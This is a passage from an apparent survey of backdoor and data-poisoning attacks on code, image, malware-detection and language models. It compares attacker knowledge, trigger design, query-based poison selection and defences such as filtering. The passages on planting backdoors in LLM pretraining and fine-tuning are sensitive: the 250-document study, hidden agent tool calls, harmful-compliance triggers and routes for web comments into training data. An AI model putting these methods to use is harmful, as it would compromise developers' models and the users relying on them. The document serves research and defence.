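| Py150 | Py150 | 76.5% | 77.2% |
| Py150 | CodeSearchNet | 65.6% | 76.9% |
| Py150 | PyTorrent | 63.3% | 76.6% |
| CodeSearchNet | CodeSearchNet | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| CodeSearchNet | Py150 | 86.2% | 94.4% |
| CodeSearchNet | PyTorrent | 91.3% | 94.5% |
| PyTorrent | PyTorrent | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| PyTorrent | Py150 | 72.3% | 79.0% |
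| PyTorrent | CodeSearchNet | 76.4% | 79.5% |

The attacks were almost equally effective with matching data, but with different data AFRAIDOOR lost about 8 percentage points on average and STAB lost about half a point. How much mismatched data weakens an attack therefore depends heavily on how the attacker uses the surrogate.

Chang and colleagues argue that AFRAIDOOR finds triggers that exploit quirks of one particular surrogate. They train their own surrogate to keep its loss low even if its parameters *w* shift slightly:

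minimise over *w* the largest value of ℓ(*w* + δ, *D_s*) for any small shift δ

A trigger that works on this surrogate can't depend on the exact parameters, so it is more likely to reflect patterns that other datasets share. When the researchers trained the surrogate in the ordinary way, the average success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.7 points, depending on the victim's dataset. That drop supports their explanation, though the special training accounts for only part of the advantage over AFRAIDOOR. Choosing the new variable names one at a time instead of jointly lowered the success rate by 0.7 to 2.7 points.

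An attacker could do without the surrogate by inserting the same unused code into every poisoned example, but such triggers are easy to find. KillBadCode, a defence that looks for unnatural code, detected practically all of them, compared with 18% to 24% of STAB's poisoned examples.

The three datasets are all public Python code, so a company's private code might differ from them more than they differ from each other. The attacker had to supply 5% of the training examples, or about 2,500 for the smallest dataset. The surrogate was always a small network unlike either victim, so the experiment shows the effect of changing the data but not of changing the architecture.

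### Changing one mismatch at a time

Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) varied architecture, training settings and access to data separately in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*. Their attacker fixes the trigger in advance and uses the surrogate model only to choose which examples to poison. The attacker prefers examples in which the trigger itself, rather than the rest of the code, changes how likely the surrogate is to give the answer the attacker wants.

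In the main test, the attacker targeted CodeBERT, a public code model that the researchers fine-tuned to recognise vulnerable functions. The attacker poisoned 0.3% of the training set, about 65 functions, and gave them false labels. One trigger rewrote a number as an equivalent expression, and the other inserted a statement that never runs.

| Surrogate that chose the examples | Rewritten number | Inserted statement |
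|---|---|---|
| None, random choice | 60.4% | 89.6% |
| Same as the victim | 67.8% | 93.5% |
| Different architecture | 64.8% | 91.2% |
| Very different training settings | 64.4% | 92.6% |
| Half of the victim's data | 70.7% | 86.2% |
| A quarter of the victim's data | 78.0% | 95.0% |

An unpoisoned model gave the answer the attacker wanted for 58% of inputs with the rewritten number and 57% of those with the inserted statement, because it often fails to recognise vulnerable code. Random poisoning with the rewritten number therefore added only about 2 percentage points.

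Lee and colleagues report that using a surrogate with a different architecture weakened the attack by at most 3 points. For the rewritten number, however, even a matching surrogate improved on random choice by only 7.4 points. A different architecture removed 40% of this benefit, and very different training settings removed 45%. With the inserted statement, the attack stayed strong mainly because it hardly needed a surrogate.

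Oddly, the surrogate trained on a quarter of the data did better than the one trained on all of it, and Lee and colleagues leave the cause open. The smaller datasets were subsets of the victim's own data, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who collects code elsewhere.

On a second task, which was to repair faulty code, changing the training settings never lowered the average success rate. Using less data lowered it by 8 to 9 points for one trigger and raised it by 6 to 9 for the other. Success rates on this task varied so much between runs that these differences are weak evidence.

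### Image models and a change of architecture

Feng and colleagues compared white-, grey- and black-box versions of the image attack Eminence. The attacker uses a surrogate model to find a faint pattern that gives pictures of every class nearly the same internal representation, in a sparse region between the classes. Because few clean pictures fall in that region, a handful of poisoned ones can determine which class the victim model assigns to it. Rare feature values help an attacker on malware data for the same reason.

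The researchers poisoned 0.01% of the training data, which for CIFAR-10 is five images out of 50,000. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 when the poisoned images kept their correct labels:

| Victim model | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 94.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| VGG13 | 94.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ViT | 97.3% | 91.2% | 90.2% |
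| SimpleViT | 93.8% | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| CCT | 96.2% | 90.2% | 88.1% |

The upper three are convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring patches. Knowing the architecture gave no consistent advantage against them. The lower three are transformers or close relatives, which relate distant parts of a picture directly. For these, the grey- and black-box attackers designed the trigger on ResNet-34, a convolutional network, and did 4 to 8 points worse than the white-box attacker. *IU* (2026) also describes a trigger that transferred well between convolutional networks but only partly to a transformer, where it succeeded 75.4% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.62%.

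Eminence also needed little surrogate data. With an amount equal to 5% of the training set, it succeeded about 90% to 92% of the time, and with 15% to 20%, almost always.

The black-box attacker isn't supposed to know the victim's task, but Feng and colleagues describe this case in their experimental setup only as a mismatch of architecture. The results are therefore good evidence about architecture and much weaker evidence about an attacker who doesn't know the task. The trigger also pushes pictures into a region where a clean model would be unsure, so some of the success could be evasion. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with more classes, the attack lowered the convolutional networks' accuracy on clean images by 2 to 8 points, which an owner might notice.

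An attack may fail to transfer because the surrogate was poor, so the failure doesn't prove that the target model is safe. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested evasion attacks across 3,540 pairs of detectors drawn from a set of 60. Attacks transferred better when the two detectors shared a base architecture or training data, and a detector that mostly resisted attacks from one surrogate could still be vulnerable to attacks from another.

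### When the transferred trigger already works without poison

Trying the trigger on an unpoisoned model, the check described earlier, also matters for surrogate attacks. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) allows this comparison because it used the same changes for both evasion and poisoning. The attacker knew 10% of the victim's initial training set and built several kinds of surrogate from it.

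On a set of Windows programs with 17 changeable features, the trigger from a matching surrogate hid all the malware from the poisoned classifier. It also hid all the malware from the clean classifier, so poisoning contributed nothing when the attacker could make changes that large. With the smallest changes, evasion alone succeeded 77.7% of the time and poisoning raised this to 85.5%. On Android apps with 50 changed features, poisoning raised the success rate from about 72% to about 87%, and all three surrogates gave nearly the same result. The increase of roughly 15 points is a better measure of the transferred backdoor's effect there than the 87% success rate.

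In the same experiments, the simulated company also ran a drift detector, a second model that picks out unusual files for analysts to inspect. Against some versions of the detector, adding more poisoned files made the attack less successful overall, because the detector learned to place files with the trigger further from ordinary benign ones. An attacker who had built a surrogate only for the classifier would have expected more poison to help.

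### Open data as a guide and as the training set

An attacker can use an open dataset to estimate what a victim's private data is like. If the victim trains on the open dataset itself, the attacker learns much more, because they may then have the exact training samples. Utomo and colleagues give their attacker this advantage, so their experiment involves no transfer between datasets.

An attacker with the exact samples can count how many training files have a given feature value and see which benign files are likely to be hard for the model to classify. An attacker with only similar data has to estimate both. Estimated counts are least reliable for rare values, which make some of the strongest triggers. A value that is rare in the attacker's data may be common in the victim's, perhaps because a customer's in-house software uses it.

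An attacker usually can't poison a finished dataset that thousands of people have already downloaded, so the poison has to arrive with newer data. If a company combines EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files with 5.4 million from a commercial feed, an outsider knows 10% of the training set and can add files to the rest.

The invented example resembles the tests in which the attacker has 10% or 20% of the victim's data, except that the known 10% would come from a different source and period than the other 90%. Severi and colleagues, the *Jigsaw Puzzle* researchers, and Yang, Lie and Papernot all took the attacker's share from the victim's own collection. Suciu and colleagues did test separately collected Android apps, and their attack without a trigger became less successful. For malware backdoors, there is still much more evidence about attackers who have part of the victim's data than about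 attackers who have different data.

### Scores, labels and the next version of the model

Queries let an attacker observe the real detector's behavior instead of guessing it. How much they reveal depends on whether the detector returns a score or only a label. Suppose a change to a harmless file raises its score from 0.02 to 0.30 on a scale from benign to malicious. The label is "benign" both times, so only an attacker who sees scores can tell that the change made the file look more suspicious and continue in that direction.

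The detector's labels are still useful because they show an attacker which harmless programs it wrongly flags, and these programs make good carriers for a trigger. The attacker can also use the detector to label a large collection of files, then train a surrogate on them.

All these answers describe the current version of the model, but the poison affects the next one, so the answers are a better guide if the company fine-tunes its model than if it trains a new one from scratch. With a new model, the attacker has to hope that similar data will again produce similar behaviour. After the update, queries can show whether the backdoor worked, which helps an attacker prepare for the next round.

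### Using a detector's scores before an update

In *RAMP*, Xin and colleagues studied the more favourable case for the attacker, in which the owner fine-tunes a raw-byte detector. The attacker sees only the maliciousness scores from the detector's current version and can't choose the labels of the harmless programs it adds to the data.

The attacker uses the scores to alter harmless programs until the current detector rates them as probably malicious, then adds a random trigger. The altered programs scored about 0.85 on average. Under the logistic-regression formula given earlier, a benign file with that score changes the weights about 42 times as much as one that scores 0.02, though the formula is only a rough approximation for neural networks.

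The researchers tested the attack on two public detectors, MalConv and a later version, MalConvGCG, and updated each with 32,000 programs. The success rates in the table are averages over five runs. The last column has two figures because the researchers tried two ways of altering the programs.

| Detector | Poisoning rate | Trigger alone | Trigger in altered programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 1% | 5% | 73% and 65% |
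| MalConv | 10% | 31% | 73% and 77% |
| MalConvGCG | 1% | 10% | 14% and 14% |
| MalConvGCG | 10% | 27% | 46% and 38% |

On MalConv, the queries turned an attack that rarely worked into one that usually did, with only 320 poisoned programs. In a control experiment, adding random bytes to the programs without using the scores gave no clear improvement, which suggests that the queries caused the gain. On MalConvGCG at the same poisoning rate, the gain was only about 4 points, well within the variation between runs. Xin and colleagues suspect that this network suppresses isolated patterns better. A trigger that earlier researchers had optimised did much better on MalConvGCG at a 1% poisoning rate, succeeding 65% of the time in unaltered programs and over 99% of the time in altered ones. Against this detector, an attacker may therefore need to optimise the trigger as well as the programs that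 carry it.

The method also takes a lot of queries. The search tried up to 1,000 versions of each program, so 320 programs could require 320,000 scores. A company could make this harder by limiting queries or returning labels instead of scores.

The altered programs also have to look malicious to the detector but harmless to the antivirus engines that set the labels. The researchers sent 200 of them to VirusTotal, where each was flagged by about 0.5 engines on average, and only 1% were flagged by five or more. With a threshold of five engines, almost none would be labeled malicious. But EMBER2024 accepts a file as benign only if no engine flags it, so a company that used this rule would discard some of the poison.

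An attacker who uploads disguised malware has the opposite aim. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* models a company that labels new files with an independent classifier. The more often disguised malware also fools that classifier, the more of it enters the training set labelled as benign. If the classifier is never fooled, the company gets correctly labelled examples and can train its model to recognise the disguise.

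### Queries that train a model

*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can learn what a set of poisoned examples will do by fine-tuning a language model on them and testing the result. Querying an existing model can't show this directly. Each query is therefore a complete training run, which limits the attacker to perhaps a few hundred.

In three tests on Llama 3 8B, an open language model, the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisoned examples the researchers used, even though the trigger, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. Trying every combination is impossible, because there are about 10²¹ ways to choose 9 examples out of 900.

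Muhamed and colleagues trained a small model to predict, from the text alone, how well a set of examples would work. They used it to rank millions of sets and ran the full test on only a few. On average, the chosen sets succeeded 30 percentage points more often than those from the best methods that score each example separately. Unlike most of those methods, theirs doesn't need access to the model's internals. The advantage comes from judging whole sets, since two examples that are effective on their own may teach the model the same thing.

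The method also worked on Kimi K2.5, which the researchers fine-tuned only through its provider's interface. Predictions learned from small training runs also held for full-sized ones, which reduces the computation needed. The attacker must still be able to fine-tune the victim's base model on suitable clean data. A security company is unlikely to offer outsiders trial runs of its next malware detector, so an attacker poisoning a malware feed would have to run these trials on a surrogate.

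## Triggers that need almost no knowledge of the model

The attackers described so far study the model by computing SHAP values, training surrogates or sending queries, but many published attacks involve none of this. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) already assumed an attacker who adds a few samples to the training data without knowing the model's architecture, its parameters or the rest of the data. If an attack can succeed with so little knowledge, keeping a feature set secret would protect very little.

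Training makes a model rely on patterns that predict the right output. An attacker who chooses both a trigger and its label can make any pattern predictive, because the two always appear together in the poisoned data. The attacker therefore doesn't have to find out which patterns the model already uses.

Dirty-label attacks on images can work with almost no knowledge of the victim model. In the CIFAR-10 tests from *Diversity Matters*, a small patch with a false label worked about four times out of five, even though the patch wasn't fitted to the victim model and the images were chosen at random.

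### Room for an extra rule

The argument assumes that a model can learn the trigger and still do its ordinary task. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) makes this assumption precise. A type of model has memorization capacity if it can fit arbitrary labels on some extra inputs while still answering correctly on ordinary ones. The paper proves that a backdoor attack exists if and only if this capacity is above zero for inputs with the trigger.

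A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If a feature is zero in every ordinary file, its weight doesn't affect how those files are classified, so training can set the weight to whatever fits the poisoned files. If the classifier had only features it needed for ordinary files, and any change to their weights caused mistakes on those files, it could not learn a trigger and still classify them all correctly.

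Large neural networks usually have plenty of spare capacity, but the theorem only establishes that some attack exists, not that any pattern will work. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) studies the effect of trigger strength mathematically, using artificial data and simple models such as logistic regression. A faint trigger may have too little effect on the model, while a very strong one makes the poisoned samples so easy to classify that they may have less influence on training. In the logistic-regression formula given earlier, a sample's effect on the weights shrinks towards zero as the probability the model assigns to the sample's label approaches 1.

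### The 250-document study

The argument applies even more strongly to language models than to image classifiers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. The "label" for a trigger is the text that comes after it, so anyone who writes a web page controls both the trigger and its label.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random word fragments. Larger models got more clean text, and the largest got over 20 times as much as the smallest.

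The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attacker didn't have to adapt the poison to the model or know how large it would be.

The behaviour was about as simple as a backdoor can be, because the model only had to produce gibberish after the trigger, not learn a particular answer. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They considered an increase of 50 a noticeable breakdown, and 250 documents raised it by more than 200.

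They also tested two more specific behaviours. They continued training a model with 6.9 billion parameters to make it switch from English to German, and they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to make it comply with harmful requests. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In the fine-tuning test, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

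### Why clean data may not dilute the poison

The logistic-regression formula may explain this, because an example changes the weight on feature *j* in proportion to *x_j*. If the trigger feature is zero in every clean example, clean examples never change its weight, however many there are. Neural networks share parameters between different patterns, so clean data can still interfere with the trigger's effect. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

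This explanation also shows that the attacker still needs to know that the trigger is rare in the training data. An attacker can easily guess that an odd string of symbols is rare in a language model's training data, but may have to count how often values occur in a dataset to find a rare trigger for a malware detector.

Whether a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough also depends on how the developer trains the model. Most training works through the data in small batches. If one of 32 examples in a batch is poisoned, it makes up a thirty-second of the data used for that step, regardless of how much clean data is in other batches. Muhamed and colleagues studied how to choose poisoned examples for language models, mostly using full-batch training, where every step averages over the whole dataset. When they doubled the clean data without adding poison, the attack's success rate fell to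 0% with full-batch training. With small batches and the same data, it still reached 71% in some runs.

### Commands instead of gibberish

Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned data and whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training (the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant). Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that 250 examples often won't be enough.

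*SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an agent issue a hidden tool call. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the attack never reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, it often did. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the training run's random seed. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, although *SilentCall* varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning test by Souly and colleagues.

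Too much poison also made the backdoor easier to detect. The model learns from clean examples to behave normally when the trigger is absent, so an attacker who adds more poison than there is clean data risks a model that misbehaves even without the trigger.

Hu and colleagues tested agents that had to learn a specific command during pretraining and remember it through three stages of clean post-training. They tried lower poisoning rates on their largest model with a trigger made of rare symbols, using one training run per rate. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the final agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 20% of prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the gibberish study, it did so for only 1.4%. The behaviour was harder than producing gibberish and also had to survive more training, so the comparison doesn't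 show which of these made the attack less effective.

The way the attacker wrote the poison had a large effect. Some documents imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others were ordinary technical texts, such as manuals and change logs, that stated the connection between the trigger and the command. With the more effective trigger, the success rate was 92.7% for the technical texts and 3.2% for the conversations. The attacker didn't know the victim's chat format, so the imitated conversations used 32 other formats, while the technical texts didn't depend on a chat format.

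But that more effective trigger required the attacker to know something about the model's users, even if they knew nothing about the model itself. It consisted of file paths that would naturally appear on the target's own computers, so the attacker wouldn't have to insert anything after the model was released.

### From a web page to the training text

These researchers all put the poison directly into the training data, but an outsider has to get it there through the developer's collection and filtering process. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that poisoned comments posted on other people's websites would succeed. They simulated the comments in copies of real pages and ran them through a published filtering process.

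Three things have to go right. The page must allow comments, which was true of 3.4% of pages. The software that extracts text must keep the comment, which it did 71.9% of the time. The page must then pass the filters, which 5.5% did. The overall chance is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, though their estimate doesn't account for spam protection that is invisible in a saved page.

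Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In one test, rewriting removed gibberish poison, but about two thirds of false claims written in natural language survived. The 250-document attack might therefore fail against a developer that rewrites its data, even though it would work on the same model without rewriting. An attacker who knows nothing about the model can still benefit from knowing how the developer processes text.

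### Raw-byte detectors and true labels

The argument is harder to make for malware detection because the attacker usually can't choose the labels. The random byte sequences that D'Onghia and colleagues added to harmless programs mostly failed as triggers. The table gives their best results for each kind of attacker. AvastNet is the second of the two raw-byte networks they tested.

| Trigger and labels | Attacker's knowledge or control | Network | Poisoning rate | Triggered malware missed |
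|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bytes, true labels | Can only add programs | MalConv | 30% | 8.5% |
| Random bytes, true labels | Can only add programs | AvastNet | 5% | 39.4% |
| Random bytes, false labels | Controls labels and training | MalConv | 30% | 79% or 91% |
| Random bytes, false labels | Controls labels and training | AvastNet | 30% | 82% or 90% |
| Internal pattern, true labels | Knows the whole model | MalConv | 0.1% | 100% |
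| Internal pattern, true labels | Knows the architecture and 20% of the original data | MalConv | 3% | 38% |
| Internal pattern, true labels | Knows only the architecture | MalConv | 9% | 32% |

MalConv already missed 4% of the test malware after an update without poison, so the random bytes with true labels achieved almost nothing against it. Adding more poison didn't solve the problem, as the attack on AvastNet worked best at a poisoning rate of 5% and did worse at 30% and above.

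The results with false labels support the argument from label control, but the labels were not the only difference between the attacks. The attacker with false labels was an insider, such as a dishonest employee, who could add the trigger to malware and decide when training should stop. The lower figure for each network comes from stopping before detection of ordinary malware got worse. With the higher figure, accuracy on clean files fell by 4.4 percentage points on AvastNet and 7.4 on MalConv.

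The last three rows of the table show how much knowledge of the model helped an attacker who could not control the labels. An attacker who knew the whole model succeeded every time by poisoning only 0.1% of the data, while one who knew only the architecture poisoned 9% and still failed two times out of three. Xin and colleagues later made random triggers work on MalConv with true labels, but they needed the detector's scores to prepare the programs that carried the triggers.

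The claim that an attacker needs no knowledge of the model is therefore much better supported for someone who controls labels than for someone who uploads files to a malware feed. It could still be true for clean-label attacks if almost any model could easily learn certain patterns.

### A trigger derived from a general fact about images

In *Checkerboard*, Yang and colleagues looked for such a pattern. Their attacker designs the trigger before seeing any training images, without using a surrogate model or queries. The attacker knows only that the model will classify natural images.

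The attacker changes images in a direction in which they rarely differ from each other. Suppose the overall brightness of photographs has a standard deviation of 50 units, and the difference between neighbouring pixels has a standard deviation of 5. Changing the brightness by 10 units is hardly noticeable among ordinary photographs, because it is only a fifth of a standard deviation. The same change to the difference between neighbouring pixels is two standard deviations, so a model can learn it more easily as a sign of the target class.

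For a pattern *δ* added with strength *α*, Yang and colleagues measure this as

separation = (*α*²/2) · *δ*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *δ*

where Σ describes how pixels vary together across images. The inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to directions with little natural variation. Computing Σ would require data, so the attacker replaces Σ⁻¹ with a general assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The pattern that maximises the separation is then one in which every pixel is changed in the opposite direction from its neighbours, like a checkerboard.

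On CIFAR-10, the researchers added this pattern faintly to 20 images from the target class and kept their labels. The attack succeeded 95.7% of the time. An unpoisoned model assigned at most 5.2% of images with the trigger to the target class, so evasion explains little of the success.

The same test shows that an arbitrary pattern would not have been enough. Random noise of the same strength succeeded 0.6% of the time, and a checkerboard with squares twice as wide succeeded 34% of the time. A similar pattern computed from all the training images reached 93.5%, so having the training data gave no advantage over the general assumption.

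The attack still depends on several things:

- **Access to the target class.** Twenty images were only 0.4% of the target class in CIFAR-10. On a set of larger photographs with 100 classes, the attacker had to alter 520 of the 1,300 images in the class to reach 84%.
- **The type of model.** With 20 images, the attack succeeded 50% and 36% of the time on two transformers. With 100 images, it succeeded 76% and 54% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can't tell how many images are enough.
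- **Control over the final input.** The attacker has to alter the picture that the model will classify, and the fine pattern has to reach the model intact. Strong blurring reduced the success rate to almost zero on CIFAR-10. A coarser pattern partly restored it, but the attacker would have to know about the blurring and used five times as many poisoned images.

Malware features have no obvious counterpart to the rule that neighbouring pixels are similar. A file's size and its number of sections, for example, aren't neighbours in any useful sense. An attacker could still use directions in which the features naturally vary little, as the rare-value triggers do, but would need a dataset to find them.

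### An attacker who supplies one class

The attacker in *Wicked Oddities*, by Nguyen and colleagues, supplies the images of a single class, such as a local partner who photographs a plant species that grows only in one region. The attacker adds a fixed trigger to unusual images, which are hard for the model to classify without the trigger.

An attacker can find such pictures with a public pretrained model, as described earlier. They can also train a small surrogate to distinguish their class from a collection of unrelated pictures, then choose the images on which it does worst. This second method doesn't require knowing what the other classes are. On CIFAR-10, with a patch as the trigger and 5% of the target class poisoned, choosing images this way raised the success rate from 31% to between 76% and 82%.

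This worked much less well for traffic signs, which look quite different from the photographs used to train the pretrained models and surrogates. With 5% of the class poisoned, the patch succeeded 6% of the time when the signs to poison were chosen at random and at most 10% when they were selected. A pattern blended into the whole image did better, but selection raised its success rate only from 36% to 47%. Even on CIFAR-10, the same patch in randomly chosen images worked 31% of the time against one network and 63% against another. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim may get a working backdoor, but can't predict how often it will succeed.

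### How trial runs reduce the number of examples

In the study by Muhamed and colleagues, the attacker who tests sets of poisoned examples in trial runs also controls the target text, so the argument from label control fully applies. On Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, this attacker had 200 trial runs and two poisoned examples among 200 clean ones. Randomly chosen pairs succeeded 16% of the time on average, and the best random pair found in all 200 trials succeeded 46% of the time. The study's selection method succeeded 72% of the time.

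In a test on Llama 3 8B, the attack's success depended heavily on the combination of examples. As researchers built a set one example at a time, the attack never succeeded with two examples, but succeeded 33% of the time with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the single most effective example didn't work at all.

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's base model can run the trials on another model, but the results are less reliable. Muhamed and colleagues chose sets on Llama 3 8B and tested them on nine other models. The chosen sets beat the best of ten random sets on six of the nine models for two of the three behaviours, and on four models for the third.

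The researchers designed these experiments to make the choice of examples matter, using the smallest number of poisoned examples that had a noticeable effect (at most nine in the tests on Llama). An attacker who can add hundreds of examples to the training data may gain much less from trial runs.

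## Whether keeping features and data secret protects a model

A company worried about poisoning could keep its features and training data to itself. Suciu and colleagues report that security companies often do this with their features, rather than with their algorithms. The argument for secrecy has four premises:

1. An attacker needs to know the features to design a working trigger.
2. The company can withhold them.
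3. The attacker can't recover them or find a good enough substitute.
4. Secrecy hurts attackers more than it hurts defenders, including outside researchers.

### Attacks that need no feature list

An attacker who controls the labels often doesn't need to know the features, as the attacks on image and language models showed. Attackers of malware detectors usually don't control the labels, but the attack by Xin and colleagues, which used only the current detector's scores, is the best evidence that they can also succeed without knowing the features. When Xin and colleagues combined their attack with either of two trigger designs by other researchers, the success rate on MalConv at 1% poisoning rose from below 10% to between 89% and 96%.

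But MalConv reads raw bytes, so its owner has no feature list to hide, and the result is weak evidence about detectors with secret hand-made features. Any edit to a file will change some of those features, even if the attacker doesn't know what they are, because adding bytes changes the file's size and the share of each byte value. The attacker can't tell how much these changes will affect the model's output. Attackers therefore need to know the features for clean-label attacks on feature-based detectors, but this knowledge matters much less in other cases.

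### Guessing, extracting and testing features

Some features are hard to hide because the file format suggests them. A company that installs its detector on customers' computers also has to ship the code that computes the features, and a determined customer can reverse-engineer that code. In 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber did this with a commercial detector, CylancePROTECT, and then evaded it. Features that a company computes on its own servers, such as a program's reputation score, are easier to protect.

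Training data is also only partly secret. If a company buys its files from a threat-intelligence platform, an attacker may be able to buy from the same platform or collect similar files elsewhere. The company's own vetted files are harder to get. But in the 2021 tests, taking away four fifths of the data made the attack only about 4 percentage points less effective, so hiding part of the data may not protect a model much.

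Suciu and colleagues argue that secrecy stops protecting a model once attacks transfer from a surrogate to the victim. This is convincing for secrecy about the algorithm but less so for secrecy about features, because most transfer tests gave the surrogate and the victim the same features. In their own test, hiding 40% of the features reduced the attack's success rate from 50% to 12%.

Queries can help an attacker check a guess about which features a detector uses. If changing one property of a file changes the detector's score, the detector probably uses that property or something related to it. In practice the result is ambiguous because one edit usually changes several features, and the test can't reveal a feature that the attacker never thinks to vary.

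### Kerckhoffs's principle and the price of an attack

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of the system, as long as the key remains secret. A key is short, few people need to know it, and its users can replace it if it leaks. Security engineers now apply the same principle to many other systems.

A feature set works poorly as a secret key because it is hard to replace after a leak. A company would have to design new features, recompute them for millions of files and retrain the model, and the file format would limit how different the new features could be. The company also might not notice the leak.

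The usual reply is that Kerckhoffs warned only against depending on secrecy. A secret that eventually leaks can still make attacks harder until then. The experiments with hidden features allow a rough estimate of how much harder. If each attempt succeeds 50% of the time, an attacker needs an average of two attempts per success. If 12% succeed, the attacker needs about eight, and each attempt in those experiments used up to 425 poisoned apps. The estimate assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful because the same hidden features could defeat all of them. It also comes from an attack without a trigger.

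The two positions are compatible, because a company can keep its feature list private and still test its defences as if the attacker had a copy. Kerckhoffs's principle rules out using the list's secrecy as a reason to skip that test.

### What defenders lose without open data

Secrecy hinders research on poisoning more than research on evasion. An outsider can test a finished detector for evasion by sending it altered files. To test for poisoning, a researcher has to train a model on poisoned data, which requires a dataset, its features and a training program.

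EMBER let people outside security companies run such tests and check each other's results on the same data. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the common-combination attack by Severi and colleagues on a neural network, and also trained a network without any poison. The unpoisoned network missed up to 90% of the malware with the trigger, so most of what looked like a backdoor in that experiment was evasion. If the dataset had been private, nobody outside the company holding it could have discovered this.

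Attackers can also practice on EMBER, but it is not any particular company's product, and a company can learn from research on it while using different features and data. Publishing a product's exact feature extraction rules would help attackers much more, and would help researchers fairly little unless the company also released enough data to train on. The argument for secrecy is therefore reasonable for product details but weak for research datasets.

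### Filters and triggers that blend in

If the features may leak, a company needs defences that work against an attacker who knows them. One option is to remove the poison before training. Severi and colleagues tested three filters on their attack with 17 changeable features and 6,000 poisoned files:

- Isolation Forest searches for unusual files.
- HDBSCAN searches for dense clusters, because files that share a trigger should lie close together.
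- Spectral signatures finds the main direction in which benign files vary and removes the 15% with the most extreme scores along it.

The filters used only the model's 32 most important features. The table shows how many of the 6,000 poisoned files each filter removed.

| Victim model | Values chosen for the trigger | Isolation Forest | HDBSCAN | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Rare values | 6,000 | 3,825 | 962 |
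| LightGBM | Low-influence values | 6,000 | 3,372 | 961 |
| LightGBM | Common combination | 204 | 1,607 | 328 |
| EmberNN | Rare values | 6,000 | 3,075 | 906 |
| EmberNN | Low-influence values | 6,000 | 2,499 | 906 |
| EmberNN | Common combination | 175 | 1,610 | 904 |

When the attacker had chosen each value separately, models retrained after filtering with Isolation Forest caught more than 99% of the triggered malware. When the attacker used common combinations of values, filtering raised LightGBM's accuracy on triggered malware only from 83.2% to 83.7%, and EmberNN's fell from 84.6% to 80.3%.

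On common combinations, Isolation Forest removed 3.4% of the poison for LightGBM and about 3% of the roughly 300,000 benign files, so removing files at random would have worked almost as well. For EmberNN, it removed 2.9% of the poison and 4.4% of the benign files, which is worse than random. HDBSCAN found more of the poison but also removed between 31% and 46% of the benign files.

The defender in these tests has the poisoned training set and a small set of trusted, labelled files, and also knows that the attacker will use important features. Without that knowledge, Isolation Forest had to search all the features. It then missed nearly all the poison on EMBER, and found only 12.5% in the PDF dataset and none in the Android dataset.

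Common combinations were the weaker attack in 2021, but a better choice of benign files later let attackers hide the poison with less loss of strength. In tests by Utomo and colleagues, the spectral signatures defense detected 59% to 98% of the poison from the most visible methods, but only 1% to 10% from two methods that still succeeded at least 79% of the time. Those success rates come from models trained on unfiltered data, but a filter that misses at least 90% of the poison seems unlikely to stop the attack.

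### Judging groups of files by a model's errors

In 2024, Severi and colleagues published a defence that looks at how a model responds to groups of files instead of how unusual each file is. It works like this:

1. Train a decision tree and keep the features it finds most useful, 16 in the case of EMBER.
2. Group the files labelled benign by their similarity in those features. The attacker can't change labels, so all the poison is among these files, and the shared trigger should concentrate it in a few groups.
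3. Assume that the largest group is clean, and train a model on that group and all the malware.
4. Measure the model's loss on each remaining group, add the 5% of groups with the lowest loss to the training data, and retrain.
5. Repeat until 80% of the groups are in the training data, then treat the rest as suspicious.

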